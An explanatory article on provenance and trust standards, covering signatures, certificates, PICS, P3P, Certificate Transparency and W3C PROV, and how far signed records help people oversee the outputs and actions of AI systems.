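# Machine-readable provenance and trust standards for overseeing AI

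## What a signed provenance record can show

Provenance is a record of what something came from, what process produced it, and who was responsible for it. Museums keep such records for paintings. Since the 1990s, standards bodies have worked on versions that a computer can read and check, first for web pages and datasets, then for photographs and video, and now for the work of AI systems. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which publishes many of the web's standards, joined this work because people on the web keep meeting contradictory or questionable information. According to W3C's *PROV-DM* (2013), provenance can help them judge what to trust.

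Someone who oversees AI systems would use these records to try to answer three questions. The first is whether a person, a camera or a model made an output, and if it was a model, which one. The second is whether a cited source exists and supports the sentence that cites it. The third is who authorised an action, such as paying an invoice or deleting a file, that was taken by an AI agent (an AI system that acts through tools or services for someone).

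Several families of standards offer partial answers. PROV is a vocabulary for describing how things came about, verifiable credentials are signed claims that their holder can show to others, and Content Credentials are signed records of a media file's origin and edits. They share a set of components, most of which are older than the standards.

### Hashes and signatures

Suppose a research institute publishes a report and attaches a one-line record: "Ruiz wrote this report on 3 March." Anyone who wants to rely on that record first needs to know that nobody has changed it or replaced the report.

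Hashes, which are short fingerprints computed from data, detect such changes. SHA-224, one of the functions in the *Secure Hash Standard (SHS)* (2012) from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), turns a text of practically any length into 224 bits. For the sentence "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog", the hash begins 730e109b in hexadecimal. Adding a full stop flips 111 of the 224 bits, and the hash then begins 619cba8e. NIST calls these functions secure because nobody can feasibly find a message that matches a given hash, or two messages with the same hash. A function can lose this property over time. Until the end of 2008, attackers could exploit weaknesses in an older function, MD5, to forge website certificates that widely used browsers accepted.

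So the institute puts the report's hash into the record, which ties the line to that exact file. It also has to sign the record, because a forger who alters the report can compute a new hash and paste it in.

A digital signature needs two matching keys, a private key that the signer keeps secret and a public key that anyone may have. NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023) approves three techniques, of which RSA is the easiest to follow with small numbers. In this example, the institute's public key is (33, 3), its private key is (33, 7), and the hash of the record is 4.

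- To sign, the institute raises 4 to the power 7 and keeps the remainder on division by 33. Since 4⁷ = 16,384 = 496 × 33 + 16, the signature is 16.
- To check, a reader raises 16 to the power 3 and again keeps the remainder. Since 16³ = 4,096 = 124 × 33 + 4, the result is 4, which matches the hash that the reader has computed from the record.

If someone has changed "3 March" to "4 March", the reader's hash will no longer match the signed one. To forge a signature for the altered line, they would need the private key, 7. Anyone can work that out from 33 = 3 × 11, but real keys use numbers of 600 digits or more, which ordinary computers can't feasibly factor. Real systems also pad the hash before signing. NIST does not expect the 2023 algorithms to withstand a large quantum computer, and the US government approved three post-quantum standards in August 2024, according to NIST's *Digital Signatures*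 page. The threat from quantum computers matters more for provenance than for uses such as logging in to a website, because people may want to rely on a provenance record decades after it was signed.

### Certificates, trust lists and revocation

Verifying the signature shows that whoever holds the private key signed the record, but not who that is. NIST gives the example of a person who generates a valid key pair, signs a message with it and claims to be the President of the United States.

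The usual remedy is a certificate, a signed statement that a certain public key belongs to a certain owner. *PKIX Certificate and CRL Profile* (Cooper et al., 2008) describes the format that web browsers and many other programs rely on. The institute's certificate might list the key (33, 3), the institute as its owner, the serial number 5021, and an expiry date of 31 December. Before signing the certificate, the issuer, known as a certification authority, should check that the applicant is the institute and holds the private key. NIST warns that if the issuer skips the check on the key, an impostor can attach their own name to a key that someone else is using and then take credit for that person's messages.

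The reader now has a second signature to check, the issuer's, and needs the issuer's public key to check it. That key may come in another certificate from another issuer. The chain ends at a limited set of issuer keys, called the trust list, that the checking program holds from the start. Suppose the institute's chain ends at an issuer called Alder. A program with Alder on its list will accept the record, while a program without Alder will report an unknown signer, even though both performed the same calculations on the same file.

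Someone therefore decides who is admitted to a trust list, and in practice it is seldom the reader. Cooper et al. advise users to review an issuer's policy before relying on its certificates, but they also design for users of limited "sophistication and attentiveness", whose software comes with the issuers already chosen. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), the industry body behind Content Credentials, keeps its own list instead of using the browsers'. According to C2PA (2025), this is because media provenance is a different problem, in which it matters that only trusted parties can issue the records.

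An issuer may also have to revoke a certificate before its end date because the owner changes its name, an employee leaves or a thief copies the private key. The issuer traditionally does this by adding the certificate's serial number to a signed, dated list that checking programs download. Issuers publish these lists hourly, daily or weekly, and Cooper et al. note that nobody is reliably warned until the next one appears. If the institute reports a stolen key at noon and its issuer publishes at midnight, the thief's forged records pass every check for those twelve hours, in addition to however long the theft went unnoticed. Asking the issuer online is quicker, but the checker must then be connected and must trust the service that answers.

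Even a genuine C2PA record becomes invalid when the signer's certificate expires, unless the record has a trusted timestamp. This timestamp is a signed statement from a timestamping service that the exact file and record existed at a given time. C2PA allows a signer who was offline to add one later, provided the certificate has not expired.

### Statements that a program can read

"Ruiz wrote this report" is clear to a person and opaque to most software. Several of the standards therefore write their statements as linked data, using a W3C model called RDF. Every RDF statement has a subject, a relation and an object, and W3C's *RDF 1.2 Primer* (2026) uses the Mona Lisa to illustrate them. Slightly shortened, one statement looks like this:

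```
wd:Q12418  dcterms:creator  dbr:Leonardo_da_Vinci .
```

Each of the three terms abbreviates a web address. `wd:Q12418` is the painting's entry in the database Wikidata, `dcterms:creator` is a relation from a widely used library vocabulary, and the last term identifies Leonardo. Because the names are the same everywhere, a program can combine this statement with one from a different site. For example, if another site lists Bob's interest in `wd:Q12418`, the program can infer that Bob is interested in a work by Leonardo.

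JSON-LD expresses the same statement in JSON, the everyday format in which web services exchange data:

```
{
  "@context": "context.json",
  "@id": "wd:Q12418",
  "creator": "dbr:Leonardo_da_Vinci"
}
```

The `@context` line points to a separate file that maps the short word "creator" to the full address of the relation and marks the value as the name of a thing rather than plain text. A developer who ignores that line still has usable JSON, which accounts for much of the format's appeal.

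The two snippets mean the same thing but have different hashes. To sign the meaning rather than one way of typing it, a signer must first convert the data to a single fixed form, a step called canonicalisation.

### Unaltered, identified, true, complete

A signed record can pass every check even if the institute's statement is false. If a language model drafted the whole report and Ruiz only corrected the spelling, the institute can still sign "Ruiz wrote this report on 3 March". A reader's software recomputes the hash and finds it unchanged. The public key matches the signature, the certificate names the institute, the issuer is on the trust list, and serial number 5021 is on no revocation list. These results are correct, because the institute did make this statement and nobody has changed it since. But no computation on the file can determine whether Ruiz wrote the report, because that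 depends on what happened in Ruiz's office.

A true statement can also mislead. If the institute had signed "Ruiz edited this report on 3 March", the line would be accurate, but readers would not learn from it that a model wrote the draft.

There are four separate things to ask of any signed record:

1. Is the record unaltered since the signing?
2. Is the signer who the certificate names?
3. Is the signer's statement true?
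4. Is the record complete?

A valid signature shows that the record has not been altered since it was signed. Together with a certificate, a trust list and a revocation check, it also shows who signed, provided the issuer correctly verified the signer's identity and the private key stayed secret. Showing that the record is true and complete requires separate evidence, such as a witness, an inspection, or a second record made by someone with no reason to collude.

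According to C2PA, Content Credentials establish whether provenance data is well formed, free from tampering and signed by someone covered by a trust list, but not whether it is "true". C2PA also concedes that provenance "is not always complete", because someone may edit a file with a tool that doesn't update the record. A later signer can then attach a new record, and C2PA holds that people can still trust the file if they trust that signer. This is reasonable up to a point, but the reader then relies on one signer's word for a history the signer may not have seen.

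RDF distinguishes between stating something and recording that someone claimed it. According to W3C, a statement is true exactly when the relation it names holds between the two things. RDF 1.2 also has a notation for recording that Alice once claimed Bob was interested in the Mona Lisa, without implying that he was. A signed record is best read like the record of Alice's claim, as good evidence that the institute claimed something.

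How much an overseer can learn from a signed provenance record depends on the question. A signature on an AI system's output leaves much unproven, because the overseer wants to know which model produced it and from what material, and those facts lie outside the file. For a citation, a publisher's signature can show that the cited page is genuine and unchanged, but somebody still has to read the page to find out whether it supports the sentence that cites it. Of these cases, a signature proves the most about authorisation. A person who states "I allow this AI agent to spend up to €50" gives permission by making the statement, much as one makes a promise, so a valid signature comes close to proving that the permission exists. It doesn't show whether the person had the right to give that permission or whether the AI agent kept within it.

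### When there is no record

Most images, documents and web pages carry no signed provenance. Content Credentials are voluntary, and C2PA acknowledges that older software and platforms routinely remove or corrupt them. When a social network shrinks a photograph for a phone screen, it changes the image data, so even an intact record no longer matches it. Someone who wants to hide where an image came from can also take a screenshot, which doesn't carry over the original record.

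When few genuine photographs carry a provenance record, a missing record is only weak evidence that an image is AI-generated. Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of genuine photographs and 2% of AI-generated images carry one. A missing record then multiplies the odds that an image is AI-generated by 0.98/0.95, or about 1.03. A viewer who initially put the probability at 50% should raise it to 50.8%. If 95% of genuine photographs carried a record, the factor would be 0.98/0.05, or nearly 20, and the viewer should raise the probability to 95%.

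A missing record is informative only where almost all legitimate content or activity has one. The open web is far from that point. A single company might reach it with its own AI agents by forcing every action through one gateway that logs it. An action with no log entry would then be a reason for alarm.

### Who records, who vouches, who checks, who acts

Any system of this kind needs four parties, and each can let the others down in its own way.

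| Party | In the institute's case | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| The one who records | The institute, with the software that writes and signs its records | Records something false, leaves out a step, loses the private key |
| The one who vouches | The certificate issuer, and the keeper of the trust list that admits the issuer | Certifies an impostor, admits a careless issuer, revokes too late |
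| The one who checks | The reader's software | Skips the revocation check, uses an outdated trust list, shows the reader nothing |
| The one who acts on the result | The reader, or an editor, platform or court | Takes "valid" to mean "true", or never looks |

Role names vary between standards. C2PA uses the terms claim generator, certification authority, validator and relying party, while NIST uses signatory and verifier.

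One organisation may fill several of the roles. If an AI company generates an image, signs the record and runs the website where people check it, outsiders have only the company's word, and additional signatures from the company don't change that. The problem is worse when an AI agent logs its own actions, because the system being overseen is then also keeping the record.

Whoever makes provenance records has to pay for certificates, software and secure key storage, while most of the benefit goes to those who act on the records. The records are of little use to them until many others have started making them.

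## Labels, privacy policies and certificates on the early web, 1995 to 2013

The web's first labelling standard faced this shortage of records almost immediately. In the mid-1990s the US Congress made it a crime to put pornography online where children could reach it. Industry backed a voluntary alternative, the Platform for Internet Content Selection (PICS), which would let parents filter what their children received.

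### PICS content labels

Under PICS, a rating organisation first publishes a machine-readable description of its scales. A site's owner, or anyone else, can then rate a page on those scales. Resnick and Miller (1996), in *PICS*, give a sample label, shown here with its dates left out and its two web addresses replaced by words:

```
(PICS-1.1 "address of the rating service" labels
 for "address of the page"
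 by "John Doe"
 ratings (l 3 s 2 v 0))
```

The last line rates the page 3 for language, 2 for sex and 0 for violence. A parent sets a maximum for each scale in the browser, and the browser blocks any page with a rating above the maximum. The label can come inside the page, in the server's reply, or from a separate "label bureau". With a bureau, a group opposed to hate speech could label a neo-Nazi site without the site's cooperation. A label can also include an optional hash of the page and an optional digital signature.

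Browser makers adopted PICS quickly, with Microsoft building it into Internet Explorer 3 and Netscape following, but most site owners did not label their sites. Phil Archer spent eight years at the Internet Content Rating Association (ICRA), which ran the best-known set of labels from 2000. ICRA often cited the 100,000 sites in its database, but Archer (2009), in *ICRAfail*, doubts that even 10,000 ever carried a label. Most of the companies on ICRA's board never labelled their own sites.

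Because so few sites had labels, the filter was nearly useless. A parent could block all unlabelled sites, which shut off most of the web, or allow them all, which let through most of what the parent wanted to block. Site owners who saw this asked why they should label their sites, and Archer thinks ICRA never had a good answer.

False labels were a much smaller problem. ICRA didn't actively check labels, but Archer recalls very few deliberate lies, because adult sites did not want children as visitors and family sites did not want to look like adult sites. He still concludes that a labelling scheme has to check its labels, because parents and well-known brands will not trust it otherwise.

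PICS also had political opponents. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) feared that governments would take over a web "already configured to accommodate massive censorship". This opposition probably hurt PICS early on, but according to Archer, free-speech advocates later came to support labelling, and it still didn't become common. W3C replaced PICS with POWDER, a successor based on RDF, in September 2009 and closed the PICS group that November. Brickley (2011) noted that RDF tools could by then do most of what PICS had done, but that few people used them for labelling.

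### P3P privacy policies

P3P, the Platform for Privacy Preferences, became a W3C standard in 2002. It let a site state in machine-readable form what personal data it collected, for what purpose, who received the data and how long the site kept it. *The Platform for Privacy Preferences 1.1 (P3P1.1) Specification* (Cranor, Dobbs and colleagues, 2006) gives the example of Claudia, a shopper whose browser fetches the policy for each part of a shop's website and compares it with her settings. If she has asked to be warned whenever a site wants her telephone number, the browser warns her at the checkout. The specification has no mechanism for making sites follow their policies, and leaves that to laws and industry programmes.

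Sites could publish a policy in two forms. The full policy was a detailed file, and the compact policy was a string of short codes that the server sent with a cookie, a small piece of data that a site stores in the browser. For example, TEL meant that the site used data for telemarketing, and IND meant that it might keep the data indefinitely.

Internet Explorer 6, 7 and 8 acted on the compact policies. By default, they rejected a third-party cookie (one set by a site other than the one the user is visiting, often an advertiser's) if it came without a compact policy or if the policy's codes indicated that identifying data was collected without offering a choice. Sites therefore faced a penalty for publishing nothing, which they had never faced under PICS.

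But the browser checked only for objectionable combinations of codes. It ignored codes it didn't recognise and did not check that required ones were present. In January 2002, one of P3P's designers was already objecting to a proposal for a compact policy that would pass the filter and include an extra code meaning, in effect, "just kidding" (Cranor 2002).

Eight years later, Leon, Cranor and colleagues (2010) at Carnegie Mellon University collected compact policies from 33,139 sites for *Token Attempt* and used a program to check them for invalid codes, missing codes and codes that contradicted each other. It found at least one error at 11,176 sites, or 34%. A few hosting companies account for many of these, and counting each domain once lowers the share to 24%. Most of the sites came from the cache of a P3P search engine, so the figures apply to sites that used compact policies, not to the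 web as a whole.

Some of the errors, such as OPT for OTP, look like honest mistakes, but others don't. Amazon's entire compact policy was the meaningless code AMZN, and Facebook's in 2009 was HONK. Microsoft's own support site recommended an invalid string, CAO PSA OUR, to developers whose cookies its browser was blocking, and the program found that string at 2,756 sites, about a quarter of those with errors. Leon and colleagues found that only 10% of the faulty compact policies came with the full policy that P3P requires, compared with 27% of the others. They infer that most of the errors come from administrators who wanted to get past the filter and gave no thought to accuracy. Nobody asked the administrators, but thousands of copies of a published workaround are hard to explain otherwise. Internet Explorer accepted about 98% of the faulty policies.

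A different string, used by 4,360 sites, may be more worrying. A post on the O'Reilly blog had offered it as a way for cookies to survive any privacy setting, and it contained none of the errors that the program could detect. Leon and colleagues searched by hand for the ordinary privacy policies of 30 of these sites. They found policies at only 15, none of which properly matched the codes.

Companies rarely faced consequences for errors in their machine-readable policies. The US Federal Trade Commission had acted against companies over deceptive human-readable privacy policies, but by 2010 it had brought no case over a machine-readable one. TRUSTe, a company that awarded privacy seals, had given its seal to 134 sites with faulty compact policies. The group working on P3P 1.1 had stopped in 2006 for lack of support from implementers, and W3C formally retired the specification in August 2018.

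### Proof and trust on the Semantic Web

Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the web, had a much more general plan. His *Semantic Web Road map* (Berners-Lee, 1998) treats PICS labels and P3P policies as simple uses of RDF and proposes adding layers on top for logic, proofs and signatures. The result would be the Semantic Web, a web of data that programs could reason about.

The proof layer relies on checking an argument, which is usually much easier than finding one. Suppose Ruiz wants to read a journal on a library's website. Ruiz's browser sends the library's server two signed statements, one from the library ("members of the university may read this journal") and one from the university ("Ruiz is a member"), together with the conclusion that Ruiz may read it. The server only has to check two signatures and one step of logic. Berners-Lee wanted programs to keep track of who had signed each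 statement so that their reasoning could take trust into account.

In *A web of trust*, Berners-Lee described the trust layer with a phrase borrowed from PGP, an email encryption program that Phil Zimmermann released in 1991. PGP needs no certification authorities, because its users sign each other's keys. If Ben has signed Dev's key, Ana's program will accept it even though she has never met Dev, provided she has told the program that Ben checks keys carefully. GnuPG, a free program of the same kind, by default requires one signature from someone the user trusts fully or three from people the user trusts somewhat. This approach prevents any single company from undermining everyone's security, but users have to judge how careful each of their acquaintances is, and few people outside technical circles ever did so.

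Berners-Lee also imagined an "Oh yeah?" button in the browser. A reader who doubted a page would press it, and the browser would look for signed reasons to believe the page.

The intended contents of the top layers were never very clear. In November 2001 Smith (2001), an Intel engineer, asked on a W3C mailing list what was being proved, what was being trusted, and whether anyone had a plan for managing the keys. Connolly (2001), of W3C, replied by pointing to a new research paper on proof-carrying authorisation, which works much like the library example. Researchers had a working version of one part of the top layers, but there was no standard.

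Work on signing was further along, and researchers had found ways to sign RDF data despite the need to canonicalise it first. In *Named Graphs, Provenance and Trust*, Carroll, Bizer and colleagues proposed naming each set of statements so that a publisher could sign the set and indicate whether it was asserting the statements. Readers would then use their own policies to decide what to accept. But by April 2009 Carroll had lost interest in special signatures for RDF. In a message that Brickley (2009) quotes, he asks "why bother?", since anyone with the original file and a signature on it can already confirm who wrote it.

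The proof and trust layers still had no standards in 2013, according to *Semantic Annotation* (2013), and few researchers were working on them. One likely reason is that there was little data to protect. Shadbolt, Hall and Berners-Lee admit in *The Semantic Web Revisited* (2006) that the idea of the Semantic Web "remains largely unrealized". Berners-Lee had also described a chicken-and-egg problem between a language for trust and standards for signatures in his 1997 talk *Web of trust*.

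Another possible reason is that people who used linked data seldom felt the need. In a discussion that includes Klyne (2013), one participant said that the context of use usually settles whether to trust data, so trust can be ignored 99% of the time. Larry Masinter of Adobe answered that anyone who believes 99% of what they read on the internet is "extremely gullible". Both may be right, since a laboratory that loads its partner's database is in a different position from a stranger browsing the web. Users still have few ways to assess individual pieces of Semantic Web data, according to *Semantic Web* (2024).

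### Certificates and the DigiNotar breach

The web's certificate system also dates from the mid-1990s, when Netscape wanted people to feel safe typing card numbers into its browser. Certificates make much narrower claims than privacy policies do. A basic one only ties a key to whoever controls a certain domain name.

Each time a browser opens an encrypted connection, it checks the certificate's domain name, expiry date and chain of issuers. If any check fails, the user sees a warning in place of the page. An owner who forgets to renew a certificate starts losing visitors the day it expires, and will probably hear about it from them. Browsers were laxer about revocation, and many accepted a certificate if the server that reports revocations didn't answer.

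The system had a serious weakness, because any issuer on the trust list could certify any site. In the summer of 2011 an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch issuer, and produced more than 500 false certificates. One of them, created on 10 July, was valid for every Google address. Whoever held its key could intercept a user's connection to Gmail and read everything, while still passing all the browser's checks. DigiNotar noticed the break-in on 19 July and revoked the false certificates it found, but it missed this one and didn't warn the public. Investigators at the security firm Fox-IT later counted about 300,000 internet addresses, nearly all in Iran, whose users had probably received the false certificate.

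The attack came to light in late August because Google had built a list of its own genuine keys into its browser, Chrome. A user in Iran saw Chrome's warning and asked about it on a Google forum. Browser makers then removed DigiNotar from their trust lists, so their browsers no longer accepted any of its certificates, including those on Dutch government websites. The company was bankrupt before the end of September.

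Google had caught the forgery only because it made both the browser and the site. Other site owners had no way to find out that an issuer had certified an impostor in their name. In June 2013, Ben Laurie, Adam Langley and Emilia Kasper of Google published a remedy called Certificate Transparency. Issuers submit their certificates to public logs, and each log's operator returns a signed receipt, a promise to add the certificate within a set time, typically 24 hours. The site presents its receipts along with its certificate. Owners can search the logs for certificates they never requested. Chrome has required such receipts for all new certificates since April 2018.

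### How a transparency log works

This arrangement would achieve little if owners had to trust the keepers of the logs. A keeper working with the intruder could delete an entry, or hide it from the one company that would object. To prevent this, the keeper arranges the entries in a Merkle tree, a structure in which a single hash depends on every entry. Here is a tree for a log with eight certificates:

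```
                   R
             /           \
          P                 Q
        /   \             /   \
      A       B         C       D
     / \     / \       / \     / \
    h1 h2   h3 h4     h5 h6   h7 h8
```

The keeper hashes each certificate to get h1 to h8. Hashing h1 and h2 together gives A, hashing h3 and h4 together gives B, hashing A and B together gives P, and so on up to the root, R. A change to any certificate changes every hash above it, including R. The keeper signs R together with the number of entries, eight, and publishes both.

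A browser can check whether the third certificate is in the log without seeing the other seven. The keeper sends it an inclusion proof of three hashes, h4, A and Q.

1. The browser hashes the certificate itself, which gives h3.
2. It hashes h3 with h4 to get B.
3. It hashes A with B to get P.
4. It hashes P with Q and compares the result with the signed R.

If the two match, the certificate is in the tree, because nobody can feasibly find other hashes that lead to the same R. Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof, so 30 hashes are enough for a log with a billion entries.

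Someone watching the log also wants to be sure that the keeper only adds to it. Say the watcher saved the root when the log had six entries. That root was the hash of P, which covers entries 1 to 4, and C, which covers 5 and 6. The keeper sends a consistency proof containing P, C and D. The watcher hashes P with C, which should give the old root, then hashes C with D to get Q, and P with Q, which should give the new root. If both roots match, the first six entries are unchanged, because both calculations use the same P and C. If the keeper had altered the second certificate, P would be different and no set of hashes would satisfy both checks.

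A dishonest keeper could still maintain two versions of the log. Suppose the eighth certificate is a forgery for Gmail. The keeper shows users in Iran a tree that contains it, and shows Google a tree with a harmless certificate in its place. Each tree passes every check by itself, but their roots differ. Once a user's program and Google compare roots, they have two different ones for a log of eight entries, both signed by the keeper. Anyone can verify this evidence without trusting the person who presents it. If Google's copy has since grown to twelve entries, Google can ask for a consistency proof from the user's root, which the keeper will be unable to supply. But someone has to compare the roots, and a user whose browser never shares the ones it has seen can be deceived indefinitely.

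A log also cannot stop a false entry. The log's keeper would have accepted the forged Google certificate, since a real issuer had signed it. With logging, Google could have found the forgery in about a day instead of the seven weeks it took in 2011. A small business that never searches the logs would not benefit. Logs for AI agents' records have the same limits.

### Why certificates spread and the others didn't

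The schemes differ most in what happened to a site that published nothing, or something false.

| Scheme | If a site published nothing | If a site published something false |
|---|---|---|
| PICS | The browser usually showed the page anyway | ICRA followed up complaints, which were rare |
| P3P compact policies | Internet Explorer rejected its third-party cookies | Internet Explorer usually accepted the cookies, and regulators did nothing |
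| Signed RDF | Hardly any program noticed | Hardly any program noticed |
| Certificates | The browser refused to treat the connection as secure | The browser showed a warning, and a careless issuer could lose its business |

Sites behaved much as one would expect from the table. PICS gave them no reason to publish labels, so few published any, and few published false ones. P3P gave them a reason to publish a privacy policy but no reason to make it accurate, and thousands of sites copied one from a blog. A program checked a site's certificate at every visit, and sites that got their certificates wrong lost visitors.

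Complexity is a rival explanation, and it has some support. Leon and colleagues cite an earlier study in which 73% of 14,720 full P3P policies contained syntax errors, which looks more like confusion than deception. ICRA's vocabulary had 46 terms, and site owners had to paste the label into their pages by hand. The American adult industry later designed its own label, a single fixed tag meaning "restricted to adults", and Archer reports that it did rather well. But certificates are no simpler than labels, since a site owner has to generate keys, prove control of the domain, install the certificate and renew it on time.

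Cost doesn't explain much of the difference either, since ICRA's basic labels were free and most certificates cost money. Small firms were even willing to pay ICRA and label their sites when they got something in return. ICRA offered them a listing on its website for $100 a year, provided that they labelled their own sites. About 400 joined, most of them because a link from ICRA raised their position in Google's results. When the listing lost that effect, the vast majority left and quickly removed their labels. Price did slow the adoption of certificates, though. Fewer than half of the pages that Firefox users loaded were encrypted in late 2015, when Let's Encrypt began issuing certificates free and automatically, and the share rose quickly afterwards.

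A few cases can't isolate one cause of adoption. Certificates also gave sites encryption, which a shop taking card payments wanted regardless of how browsers treated sites without it. The adult industry's tag spread without any penalty for omitting it, apparently because it suited the industry politically. Sites had a reason to adopt both, and a browser's warning is only one such reason.

It also matters that a browser can test the claims in a certificate. Leon and colleagues expect that errors would have become rarer if Internet Explorer had rejected faulty compact policies, though they concede that harder-to-detect errors might have become more common. Microsoft could have blocked HONK with a few lines of code, but not the string from the O'Reilly blog, because its codes were valid and only someone who knew what the site did with its data could tell that they were false. Similarly, a program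 that checks the citations in AI-written text for dead links cannot tell whether a working link supports the text.

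## The W3C PROV vocabulary, from 2006

Unlike most web publishers, scientists who analyse data with long chains of software need provenance records for their own use, to repeat an analysis or find the step that went wrong. By the mid-2000s many of them used workflow systems, programs that run each step in turn, pass the data along and can log every step automatically. But each system kept its log in its own format, so a scientist who received data from a colleague with a different system often couldn't trace it any further back.

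### From the Provenance Challenges to a standard

In May 2006, about 50 researchers met at a workshop in Chicago and agreed to compare their systems on a single task, which they called the Provenance Challenge. Each team recorded the provenance of the same analysis, which averages a set of brain scans, and used the record to answer the same list of questions. Sixteen or seventeen teams took part (accounts differ). In the second, harder challenge, which ended in June 2007, the teams assumed that different systems had run different steps of the analysis. Each team had to piece together other teams' records to answer the questions.

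These discussions led to the Open Provenance Model (OPM). The project's website, Open Provenance, dates the model's first version to December 2007. *The Open Provenance Model Core Specification (v1.1)* (Moreau, Clifford and colleagues) describes the past as a graph of artifacts, processes and agents, joined by five kinds of relation. In one of its examples, John (an agent) controls the baking (a process), which uses butter, eggs, sugar and flour (artifacts) and generates a cake (another artifact). About 15 teams exchanged OPM records in a third challenge in 2009. *The Rationale of PROV* (Moreau, Groth and colleagues, 2015) takes the results as evidence that the work was ready for a standards body.

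W3C started with a study group, which collected 33 use cases and then wrote three broader scenarios to represent them (Gil, Cheney and colleagues, 2010, *Provenance XG Final Report*). One concerns a fictitious news site that wants to know who first tweeted that a panda was leaving Chicago's zoo, and whether anyone has altered the photograph. The working group that followed handled 666 issues and held 152 teleconferences, and W3C published the PROV documents on 30 April 2013. Four of them are full standards. PROV-DM defines the model, PROV-N is a notation for people to read, PROV-Constraints defines what makes a record valid, and *PROV-O* expresses the model as linked data.

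### Entities, activities and PROV agents

An entity is anything whose history someone wants to describe, such as a file, a car or an idea. An activity is something that happens over a period of time, such as editing the file or driving the car. A PROV agent is a person, an organisation or running software that bears some responsibility for what happened. The term is much broader than "AI agent" and can include even a grammar checker.

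Seven relations connect them:

| Statement | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `used(a, e)` | Activity a used entity e |
| `wasGeneratedBy(e, a)` | Activity a produced entity e |
| `wasDerivedFrom(e2, e1)` | Entity e1 had some influence on entity e2 |
| `wasInformedBy(a2, a1)` | Activity a2 used something that activity a1 produced |
| `wasAssociatedWith(a, ag)` | PROV agent ag had a role in activity a |
| `wasAttributedTo(e, ag)` | PROV agent ag bears some responsibility for entity e |
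| `actedOnBehalfOf(ag2, ag1)` | PROV agent ag2 acted for ag1, who keeps some responsibility |

The last relation has no counterpart in OPM, where an agent could control a process but could not act for another agent.

Derivation is a stronger claim than use. W3C gives the example of an artist who mixes some paint and never puts it on the canvas. The painting session used the paint and produced the picture, but the picture does not derive from the paint. A program therefore can't infer derivations from a list of inputs and outputs, so somebody has to state them.

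### A chart drawn by a language model

Suppose Dana, a newspaper reporter, asks a language model how burglary has changed in her city. The model draws a chart from figures that Edith published for the national statistics office, and then writes an answer around the chart. (Moreau and colleagues use a similar example, in which a newspaper makes the chart itself.) In PROV-N, the record first lists everything involved:

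```
entity(ex:dataset, [ ex:version="1" ])
entity(ex:question)
entity(ex:chart)
entity(ex:answer)
entity(ex:instructions, [ prov:type='prov:Plan' ])

activity(ex:publish)
activity(ex:plot)
activity(ex:reply)

agent(ex:edith,  [ prov:type='prov:Person' ])
agent(ex:office, [ prov:type='prov:Organization' ])
agent(ex:model,  [ prov:type='prov:SoftwareAgent' ])
agent(ex:dana,   [ prov:type='prov:Person' ])
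agent(ex:paper,  [ prov:type='prov:Organization' ])
```

The prefix `ex:` abbreviates a web address chosen by whoever writes the record. The second part describes what happened:

```
wasGeneratedBy(ex:dataset, ex:publish)
wasAttributedTo(ex:dataset, ex:edith)
actedOnBehalfOf(ex:edith, ex:office, ex:publish)

used(ex:plot, ex:question)
used(ex:plot, ex:dataset)
wasGeneratedBy(ex:chart, ex:plot)
wasDerivedFrom(ex:chart, ex:dataset)
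wasAttributedTo(ex:chart, ex:model)
wasAssociatedWith(ex:plot, ex:model, ex:instructions)
actedOnBehalfOf(ex:model, ex:dana, ex:plot)
actedOnBehalfOf(ex:dana, ex:paper, ex:plot)

used(ex:reply, ex:chart)
wasGeneratedBy(ex:answer, ex:reply)
wasDerivedFrom(ex:answer, ex:chart)
wasAssociatedWith(ex:reply, ex:model)
```

`ex:instructions` is a plan, PROV's term for a set of steps that a PROV agent intends to carry out. Here it might be the newspaper's standing instructions to the model. W3C doesn't specify what a plan must contain, and naming one doesn't show that the model followed it. But an overseer who has the plan and the logged steps can compare them.

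*Constraints of the PROV Data Model* (Cheney, Missier and colleagues, 2013) gives rules that let a program infer some statements missing from a record. The plotting used a dataset that the publishing produced, so the program can infer `wasInformedBy(ex:plot, ex:publish)`. It can also infer that Dana had a role in the plotting, because the model acted for Dana in it.

### Which outputs are affected if the dataset is wrong?

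Suppose the statistics office finds that it counted some burglaries twice. If the newspaper keeps its records as linked data, it can search them with SPARQL, the standard query language for RDF:

```
SELECT ?output
WHERE { ?output prov:wasDerivedFrom+ ex:dataset }
```

The query returns the chart and the answer. The plus sign makes the program follow the relation through any number of steps. Without it, the program would find the chart but miss the answer, because Cheney and colleagues include no rule that derivation carries over from one step to the next. Leaving that rule out makes sense, because the answer may discuss a district that the double counting didn't affect. The query therefore gives the newspaper a list of outputs to check, some of which may be fine.

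The list can also be too short. If the newspaper's software logs inputs and outputs but nobody states the derivations, the query returns nothing. The newspaper could instead search for everything produced by an activity that used the dataset. But if the same activity also produced a map of police stations from another file, the search would return the map too.

Derivation is harder to record for generated text than for charts. When a plotting program reads one file and draws one chart, the chart's source is obvious. A language model may receive twenty documents before it writes a sentence, and a log can list all twenty without showing which ones influenced the sentence, so whoever records a `wasDerivedFrom` relation for it is partly guessing.

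A provenance record also needs to distinguish between versions of a source. If the office puts the corrected figures at the old web address, and the record contains only that address, a later reader will think that the chart came from the corrected figures. W3C addresses this by treating each version as a separate entity, which the record can link to the earlier version as a revision.

For citations, PROV has two kinds of derivation, quotation and primary source. W3C illustrates the second with Charles Minard's 1869 map of Napoleon's Russian campaign, for which Minard "probably" used the journal of a pharmacist in Napoleon's army. W3C acknowledges that people may disagree about what counts as a primary source. A program can follow either relation from an AI-written passage to its source page, but it has to rely on the record-keeper for whether the passage quotes the page accurately or the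 page supports the passage.

### Who was responsible for the chart?

The second query starts at the chart and follows the statements about responsibility:

1. `wasAttributedTo` leads from the chart to the model.
2. `actedOnBehalfOf` leads from the model to Dana.
3. The same relation leads from Dana to the newspaper, where the chain ends.

Each delegation has to match the activity `ex:plot`, because the same model may serve thousands of people and a query that ignored the activity would return everyone the model had ever acted for. W3C makes the activity optional in a delegation statement, which is unfortunate for anyone overseeing a shared AI system. If the fault is in the data rather than the plotting, a similar search from the dataset leads to Edith and the statistics office.

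PROV can list everyone involved, but it cannot state how much responsibility each bears. W3C gives the example of a student who acts for a supervisor, who acts for a department chair, who acts for a university, where all four are responsible in some way.

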